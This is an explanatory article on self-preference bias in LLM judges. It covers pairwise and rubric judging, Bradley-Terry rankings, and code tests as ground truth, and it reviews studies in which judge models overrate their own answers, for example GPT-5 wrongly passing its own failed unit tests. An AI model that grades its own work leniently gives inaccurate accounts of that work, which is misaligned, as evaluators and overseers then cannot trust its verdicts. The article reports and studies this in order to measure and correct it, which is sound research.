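# Self-preference bias in LLM judges, and why models are ranked by running their code instead

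## How language models are ranked by judges and by tests

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to a written request. Developers and buyers compare these models on leaderboards. Since 2023, evaluators have often used another language model, called an LLM judge, to read the answers of the competing models (the candidates) and either pick the better one or score each one separately. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is a judge's tendency to overrate answers from other models in its own family, as when one Qwen model grades another. Either bias can move a candidate up or down a ranking for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers.

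When the answers are programs, evaluators can run them and check what they do instead of asking a judge. This is called execution-based verification, and its result does not depend on who wrote the code. It is one source of ground truth, meaning a verdict on correctness that does not come from the judge under study. It works only when someone can specify in advance what a correct answer does, which nobody can do for a travel essay or a piece of advice.

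### What a judge reads

An LLM judge is usually an ordinary chat model given a special prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the full text of its judge prompt. The default version contains the user's question, two answers labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and instructions. The judge is told to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to explain its comparison briefly, and to finish with a fixed code for A, B or a tie, which a script can read. The prompt does not name the models that wrote the answers, so a judge that favours its own work must be reacting to something in the text.

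Choosing between two answers in this way is called pairwise comparison. In direct scoring, the judge sees a single answer and gives it a mark, from 1 to 10 in the same study. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many candidates, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a mark may not reflect a small difference between two answers, and that marks are likely to shift more than comparisons do when evaluators change the judge. Evaluators can also add a reference solution to the prompt. In a small trial with ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt. It did so in 3 of 20 cases when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand without seeing the candidates' answers.

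In rubric-based evaluation, the newer format, the judge receives yes-or-no criteria and decides whether the answer meets each one. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to go to an emergency department. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes the format as increasingly popular and notes that it removes both the order of answers and the numerical scale. Its medical example, a benchmark called HealthBench, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, some of which count against an answer that meets them. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes a set of 100 tasks about long professional documents. The judge checks one criterion at a time, seeing the task and the answer but not the candidate's name,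 and an attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion.

### From verdicts to a ranking

Marks and ticked criteria need only averaging or counting. Pairwise verdicts take more work. The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that a candidate wins. Suppose that a judge compares three candidates, A, B and C, on 150 questions, taking each pair once per question and never declaring a tie:

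| Candidate | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Win rate | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100 | 120 | 73% | 4 |
| B | 50 | – | 100 | 50% | 2 |
| C | 30 | 50 | – | 27% | 1 |

The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives every competitor one positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

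P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A should beat B in 4 cases out of 6, B should beat C in 2 out of 3, and A should beat C in 4 out of 5. The table shows these proportions. Real verdicts don't fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only the ratios matter, since strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would give the same predictions. A leaderboard therefore has to set one model's strength to an arbitrary value. Many leaderboards also convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where doubling a model's strength adds about 120 points.

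In this example, the win rate alone would have produced the same order. The fitted strengths become useful when candidates have met different opponents, because a high win rate against weak models proves little. They can also predict the results of missing comparisons. If all 150 comparisons between A and C were deleted from the table, the remaining verdicts would still give strengths of 4, 2 and 1, which predict that A beats C 80% of the time. Evaluators rely on this to save money by running fewer comparisons. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) ranked 27 models on 1,318 school mathematics questions using about 100,000 comparisons, when a full set of pairs would have required about 460,000. Only about 7% of model pairs were ordered differently than they would have been by the models' actual accuracy.

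Rating each model with a single strength assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as the standard case where this fails, because no set of strengths can reproduce a cycle. If a judge preferred A's style to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's, the Bradley–Terry model would still produce a ranking.

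Evaluators also used the method on human votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Its operators first published Elo scores, then switched to Bradley-Terry, which they considered the better statistical estimate. Elo updates its scores after each comparison, whereas Bradley-Terry fits all the comparisons together.

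Replacing the visitors with a judge requires little more than a prompt. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult requests drawn mostly from technical problem-solving. The judge compares each candidate's answer with that of one fixed baseline model, such as an early GPT-4, in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per candidate. It grades its preference on a five-point scale, so a heavy defeat counts more than a narrow one. Arena-Hard-Auto then uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the verdicts into an estimated win rate against the baseline, and ranks the candidates by that rate.

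### Why judges spread

Cost was one reason to use LLM judges instead of human voters. Li and colleagues put the price of evaluating one model on their benchmark at $20. They listed the cost as "very high" for the website with human voters, where each model needs more than 10,000 prompts. The price per verdict has since become trivial. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paid about a tenth of a cent per verdict with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about one and a half cents with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, including two calls to the judge each time. Speed also mattered, because a developer who wants to compare this week's version of a model with last week's cannot wait for thousands of people to vote.

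Judges also filled a gap left by older benchmarks. Users strongly preferred chat models to the untuned models they were built from, but multiple-choice tests could not reliably distinguish the two. Software that measures word overlap with a reference answer is of little use for open questions with many good answers.

The main evidence that LLM judges' verdicts are not arbitrary came from Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on tasks ranging from writing and role-play to mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 judged the pairs too. On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With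 ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance.

The headline figure of 85% agreement covers only pairs where both the judge and the voter picked a winner, 859 votes out of 1,343. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. Leaderboard readers mostly want to know the order of the top models, which are closely matched, and the judge and voters disagreed most often on such pairs. The figure also measures agreement with people's preferences, so when voters prefer a wrong answer for its confident tone, a judge that also prefers it scores well.

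The same study described two biases in LLM judges. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, usually the first. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers and then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 did so in only 24%. They recommended judging every pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. To measure length bias, they lengthened 23 answers by adding reworded copies of lists the answers already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

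Soumik found different biases in five later models. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, their position bias was at most 0.04. Length preference ranged from 0.44 for Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, which favoured longer answers, to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favoured shorter ones. Formatting had a larger effect in most of the models. Four of the five strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. An evaluator can correct for position bias by swapping the order of the answers. A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to isolate, because swapping doesn't remove the author's style. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this preference but left the question open.

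### Running the code instead

A test starts from a different question, namely whether the program does what the task asked. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built a benchmark of 164 short Python problems called HumanEval on this principle. One problem asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd ones that stand in even positions. Python counts positions from zero, so the first, third and fifth items are the ones that qualify. A correct answer fits on two lines, where `lst[::2]` stands for every second item of the list, starting with the first:

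```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(n for n in lst[::2] if n % 2 == 1)
```

A unit test is a small program that calls a piece of code and checks the result. A test for this function could call it with the list 5, 8, 7, 1 and check that it returns 12, because the items in even positions, counting from zero, are 5 and 7, and both are odd. A candidate that counts positions from one would select 8 and 1 instead, discard the 8 because it is even, return 1, and fail the test.

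A third candidate might ignore whether items are odd and add every item in an even position. It also returns 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1, and it correctly returns 9 for a list of five threes. Another of the problem's examples, the list 30, 13, 24, 321, exposes the mistake because the function returns 54 instead of 0. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. OpenAI's Codex, the model the benchmark was built to measure, had a 0.17 probability of solving this problem in a single attempt.

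An input-output check runs a whole program on a given input and compares its output with the expected one, without calling any function by name. Chen and colleagues describe this as the usual form in APPS, a collection of 10,000 coding problems, where most of the test tasks ask for a program that reads text and prints text. If the task above were recast in this form, the checking software would start the candidate's program, send it the line "5 8 7 1", wait for it to finish and collect what it printed. The program passes this check if it printed "12". It fails if it printed "13" because it added all the odd numbers regardless of position. Under an exact comparison, "The sum is 12" also fails, although the arithmetic is right.

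Tests can also grade a repair to large existing software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, in which a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). One test runs the function on that expression and checks the result. This test fails before the repair and should pass afterward. Other tests passed before the repair and must still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The model being graded sees the bug report and the code but none of the tests.

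Ranking candidates by test results doesn't require a statistical model. Each candidate's score is the share of tasks it solved, or a related figure such as pass@k (the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all tests), and candidates with higher scores rank higher. A candidate's score doesn't depend on which others it is compared with.

Evaluators now use both tests and LLM judges. The main index of Artificial Analysis includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a task counts only if every test passes. It also includes AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects on which LLM judges compare reports for depth of analysis and presentation. A third component, FrontierCode 2.0, applies both tests and a judge's rubric to the same code. Artificial Analysis draws its AA-Briefcase judges from a panel of three models by different developers, citing a judge's bias towards its own model or family.

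Researchers disagree about whether self-preference bias deserves so much attention, and the evidence supports four partly conflicting views. The first is that judges favour their own answers often enough to distort an evaluation. The second is that most of the apparent preference is either deserved, because strong models both write good answers and judge well, or ordinary error on questions the judge could not have answered itself. The third is that rankings should be based on running code where possible, since a program gets the same test result whoever wrote it. The fourth is that LLM judges are still needed, because most of what people want from a model cannot be tested by running code, and that evaluators can measure and correct the judges' biases.

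## The case that LLM judges favour their own outputs

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be right, because strong models tend to write good answers. To establish bias, researchers therefore have to show that a judge rates its own answers higher than they deserve. Their experiments since 2023 differ mainly in whether they measure an answer's quality by human votes, the opinion of other judges, or a check that a computer can run.

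### Extra wins in MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues called the effect self-enhancement bias, a term from social psychology. They compared six models' win rates under each LLM judge with their win rates under human voters, leaving out ties. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

Zheng and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from this because the data were limited and the differences small. The judges also rated some other models, not just themselves, more highly than the voters did. A controlled experiment would have needed the same answer in two models' styles, and the researchers saw no easy way to restyle an answer without making it better or worse.

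### Recognising one's own text

A judge can favour an anonymous text for being its own only if it can tell that it wrote the text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models can recognise their own text and whether this ability causes them to prefer it. They called the ability self-recognition, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself.

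Three models, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They wrote one sentence per article for XSUM and three or four short highlights per article for CNN/DailyMail. Both collections also contain summaries by people. The researchers then showed a model an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and asked either which was better or which one it had written. The model replied "1" or "2". The researchers took the probability it assigned to the reply for its own summary and averaged it over both orders of the summaries, so a score of 0.5 means no preference.

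GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 50% too, though Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. The models' scores also gave evidence of self-preference. Suppose GPT-4 scores its own summaries at 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 scores its own at 0.6 on the same pairs. These scores add up to 1.3, but they would add up to 1 if the two judges agreed about quality, whoever wrote the better summaries. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 1 for every pair of models, so on at least some articles both models preferred their own summaries. However, the weaker judges were inconsistent. When the order of the summaries was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

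Next the researchers raised self-recognition by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries from 500 articles, labelled to show which one the model had written. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition across the fine-tuned versions. The effects of training on one collection of articles carried over to the other.

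To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Panickssery and colleagues also trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These models showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, whatever the training task. In a last experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

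Panickssery and colleagues called this initial evidence that recognition causes preference. They had no independent measure of which summary was better, so some of the preference may have been justified. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-examined such findings and attributed much of the effect to judges' errors on questions they cannot answer.

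### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation for the bias that doesn't require a judge to recognise its own output. They first measured the bias against human votes from Chatbot Arena, using eight 2023-generation models as judges. When voters preferred GPT-4's answer to a rival's, GPT-4 agreed with them in 94.5% of cases (1,852 of 1,960). When voters preferred the rival's answer, GPT-4 agreed in only 42.5% (118 of 278). The difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight. Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also had clearly positive differences, while three models had negative ones.

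In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that a language model cannot see the objects around the user and then listed some. The voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its own answer. Neither answer is wrong, which shows a weakness of using human votes as the standard. GPT-4 had won 1,960 of the 2,238 votes, so many of its losses were probably close, and even a neutral judge would often have chosen GPT-4's answer in those cases.

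The proposed cause is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a particular model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of n tokens to which the model gave the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If every token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it mostly chooses tokens to which it assigns high probability.

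Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and counted how often LLM judges and human voters chose each answer. Four of the six models they could examine favoured the less surprising, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For most of the six, the tendency was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. On this account, a judge favours text it might well have written, whether or not it did. That would also explain family preference, since text from one model tends to be familiar to related models.

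Wataoka and colleagues could not test this explanation on the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI did not make the necessary probabilities available for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They did find that Llama 2 and Llama 3 favoured familiar text more strongly than human voters did, but they had no votes on those models' own answers.

### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

Style and quality are hard to separate in written answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having models judge selections of ready-made sentences instead of their own prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients, 30 times, from the same pool of 200 sentences, so the wording did not depend on the model. Every model still had recognisable habits in what it chose, and a simple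 classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average marks, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.51. However, other judges also rated some of those selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual judges still differed widely, so biases in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average.

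The bias returned when the researchers labelled the selections. They took selections that a judge had scored almost equally and told it that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points more with the first label than with the second, and its true origin made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher marks to selections labelled as their own. Six of them both raised the scores of those selections and lowered the scores of the rest. For written research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own added about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for overall quality but slightly lowered the marks for feasibility.

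Other label experiments found less self-preference. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok judged sets of cyberattack defences that were falsely labelled with an author's name. The average shift towards a judge's own name was zero. Gemini and Grok shifted slightly against their own names, so ChatGPT, Claude or both must have shifted towards theirs. Anthropic tested whether its models rate a conversation more highly when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Claude Opus 4.6 added less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 added more.

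Labels naming the author cannot explain self-preference on a leaderboard that hides which model wrote each answer. They matter when a developer asks a model to check or improve its own earlier answer, because the model learns from the request that it wrote the answer.

### Pairs of equal quality

A fair judge should not keep choosing its own answers over equally good ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* with 20 models, mostly from 2025. Each model answered 100 everyday requests. Two outside judges, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, once in each order. A choice counted only if the model picked its own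 answer both times.

Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline from this rate. The baseline was how often the same judge twice picked a designated answer from a pair where neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model by the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three had a bias near zero.

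Seven of the 20 models were too weak as judges for their figures to mean much, because they failed to reach 80% accuracy even when one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Of the remaining 13, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Being a good judge did not prevent bias, since LongCat was the best of the 20 at spotting the better of two very unequal answers and also the most biased.

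The method relies on two LLM judges to decide which pairs count as equal. Their scores agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Three human experts, given cases chosen to be close, agreed with the resulting classification 79.8% of the time. The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues hoped. It includes every pair of rivals in both roles, so it equals half the rate at which a judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for inconsistent verdicts but not for stylistic preferences, so a judge that scores bullet points highly and writes a lot of them would still appear to favour its own outputs.

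### Checking every verdict with a program

Pombal and colleagues tested judges against facts that a computer can check instead of opinions about quality. They used IFEval, which has 541 requests with instructions such as "no commas", and a short program can check whether an answer obeyed each instruction. They also used 177 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which have 5,685 hidden unit tests in total. They turned every instruction and every test into a rubric criterion for the judge to mark as met or not. For code, the judge had to work out by reading whether a program would pass a given test, and the researchers got the true answer by running the test.

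Twelve models released in 2025 served as both candidates and judges. For each judge and candidate, Pombal and colleagues calculated an overestimation rate:

overestimation rate = failed criteria that the judge marks as met / all criteria that the candidate failed

They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for unrelated models:

self-preference ratio = rate for the judge's own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers

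A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient towards other models as towards itself. The denominator excludes models from the judge's own family, because family preference would distort the comparison. Only failed criteria count, so a strong model isn't penalised for correctly approving its own good work.

| Judge | Accuracy on code | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio on code | Ratio on IFEval |
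|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.47 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 1.05 |
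| Qwen3 30B | 79% | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30 |

On code, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1. On IFEval, eleven had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. Failures on IFEval were scarce, and GPT-5 broke only 32 instructions, wrongly approving seven of those failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own code here but disfavoured its own answers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, so the direction of the bias may depend on the task.

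GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, but it also had the highest ratio. Both are possible because only 337 of its roughly 68,000 verdicts were on tests that its own programs had failed. Each judge gave one verdict for each test on each of the twelve models' programs. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests, or 38%, which lowered its overall accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. On unrelated models' programs, it wrongly passed 252 of 17,722 failed tests. The average of its error rates for those models was 1.9%, so its ratio was 38 divided by 1.9, or 20.

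The ratio therefore looks more alarming than the error rates behind it. GPT-5 caught 62% of its own failures. If it made no other mistakes about its own programs, the 128 errors would raise its share of passed tests by about two percentage points. Llama 4 Scout is a much worse judge despite its ratio of only 1.17, because it wrongly passed most of the failed tests it saw, whoever wrote the program. Even so, GPT-5's gap between 38% and 1.9% is also the widest in the table in percentage points.

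Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, which could make these models look biased towards their own outputs when they aren't. Pombal and colleagues rated each program's difficulty by how accurately all twelve judges assessed it. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests belonged to programs that the judges got right less than 70% of the time, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest programmer. The researchers then recalculated the ratio among programs of similar difficulty. GPT-5 had failures in five difficulty groups. Its ratio was between 7.4 and 14.7 in four of them, and in the easiest it wrongly passed none of its own failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8 among programs that the judges assessed with 50% to 90% accuracy. GPT-oss-120B's ratio followed no clear pattern, ranging from 0 in the easiest group to 8.4 in one of the harder ones.

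A second control used only tests that both GPT-5 and one rival had failed. On the 209 tests that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to approve its own program as Claude's. On the 247 that GPT-5 and Qwen3 235B both failed, the ratio was 12.3. The margins of error are wide, but both ratios are clearly above 3, so difficulty explains part, but not all, of the original ratio of 20. Even when two programs fail the same test, one mistake may be easier to spot than the other. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the program may also misunderstand it when judging, and would then approve its own error without favouring itself as the author.

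Pombal and colleagues also tested the two older explanations, self-recognition and familiarity, on the nine open-weight judges. They asked each judge whether it had written a given answer. On code, the combined self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not, which fits the account of Panickssery and colleagues. Familiarity explained the code results less well, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the programs with the lowest perplexity, where judges' own programs and others' were about equally familiar. On IFEval the same comparison gave 0.94, so familiarity could account for the small remaining bias there.

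In tests on IFEval with the nine open models, the bias was much stronger when a judge chose between two answers, as many leaderboards require, than when it checked or scored one answer at a time. More reasoning did not reduce the bias. At high reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The researchers found self-preference under subjective medical criteria too, and a majority vote among several judges reduced the bias without removing it.

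### Tests on newer models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, September 2026), a Stanford-led study, covers the newest models to be broadly tested. It used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. All eight answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked the eight anonymous answers to every question. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranked its own answer third and the others ranked it fifth on average, the bias was 2 places.

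All eight judges, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest, favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias persisted when Ansari and colleagues removed the marking criteria. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias by about 0.09 places, whereas the experiment with "your own" labels would suggest an increase. In simulated consultations with a patient, the bias was 0.53 to 0.62 places.

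Because every judge ranks the same answers, a strong model won't appear to favour itself just because it writes well. But the study has no ground truth. A model that considers one treatment best will recommend it when answering and favour it when judging. If that model is right and the other seven are wrong, the higher rank it gives its own answer is deserved.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, adds human verdicts, though mostly for older models. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than human labellers do, then subtracts the same excess among six control judges. This removes any preference that the control judges share but people do not. After this subtraction, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 percentage points, and most other related pairs also showed a positive bias.

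Other recent tests found no self-preference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-oss-120B did not favour its own summaries, although Pombal and colleagues had measured a ratio of 6 for the same model on code. The summary experiment had no human reference and only one judge that assessed its own work, so it could have missed a modest effect.

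*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compares judges with a more reliable standard, because its tasks require a model to call the right software tools and a program can check the calls. GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 1.2 percentage points on average. Its errors on four other models' work ranged from 2.4 points too low to 3.4 points too high, so it did not favour its own work overall. However, this average covers successes as well as failures, so it can look normal even when a judge overlooks its own failures far more often than those of other models. For example, GPT-5's 128 wrongly passed tests on LiveCodeBench would have raised its own score by only about two points, which is also within the range of GPT-5.4's errors on other models' work.

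## The case that most self-preference is deserved or is judging error

Studies since 2025 have tested two explanations for self-preference that do not involve bias. The first is that the judge's answers really are better. The second is that a judge that got a question wrong cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Each explanation accounts for a good part of the self-preference that earlier experiments measured.

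### When the judge's own answer is right

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions (from the MMLU test) and a set of short Python problems (MBPP+). They checked the mathematics and multiple-choice answers against the correct ones and ran the programs against tests. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven candidates, which ranged from the tiny Llama 3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the judge picked a different winner each time.

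Only comparisons in which exactly one answer is correct can show whether a judge chose well. In these comparisons, models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges. The correlation was 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Better solvers also picked their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82.

These correlations are weaker evidence of fairness than they look. Suppose that every judge voted for itself every time. The best solvers would still be the most accurate judges, because their own answer would most often be the correct one. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore also separated legitimate self-preference, where the judge picks its own answer and that answer is right, from harmful self-preference, where it picks its own wrong answer over a right one. They calculated two figures:

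legitimate share = votes for the judge's own correct answers / all votes for its own answers

harmful rate = votes for the judge's own wrong answers / all comparisons where its answer is wrong and the rival's is right

Both can be high at once. Say a judge's answer is the correct one in 90 of 100 such comparisons. If it votes for itself in 85 of those 90 cases and in 8 of the other 10, its legitimate share is 85/93, or 91%, and its harmful rate is 80%. The strongest judge in the study, Qwen2.5-72B, showed this pattern:

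| Judge | Legitimate share: MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ | Harmful rate: MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 84.1% | 85.1% | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 96.6% | 88.8% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% | 69.4% | 77.2% | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 51.8% | 33.3% | 53.4% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |

When the large models voted for themselves, they were usually right. But the legitimate share depends heavily on the opponent, and most of the seven candidates were small or old models. Against GPT-4o alone, Qwen2.5-72B's legitimate share was still 87% on MATH500 but only 45% on MMLU and 40% on code, so more than half of its votes for itself on those last two were mistakes. Models at the top of a leaderboard are also closely matched, so the averages in the table overstate how often a judge would be right to vote for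 itself there.

The harmful rate of 86% also needs care because it is an unweighted average of seven rates, one for each rival. Five were 100%, while the rates against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small were 53% and 50%. Qwen2.5-72B rarely failed a problem that a much weaker model solved, so some of the 100% rates must come from only a few cases. On MATH500 and MMLU, better solvers tended to have higher harmful rates, which Chen, Wei and colleagues interpreted as overconfidence. The relationship was weaker on code.

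In Chae and colleagues' experiment on story ingredients, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections further above the others' than any other judge did. Nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's selections among the best, so it largely deserved its high marks. However, the bias that remains after correcting for quality doesn't seem to depend on how good a model's answers are. Yang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the quality of a model's answers and how much it favoured them over equally good ones. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges' biases ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places, and the two OpenAI models had the largest, although their answers ranked second and fourth.

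### A standard for tasks without right answers

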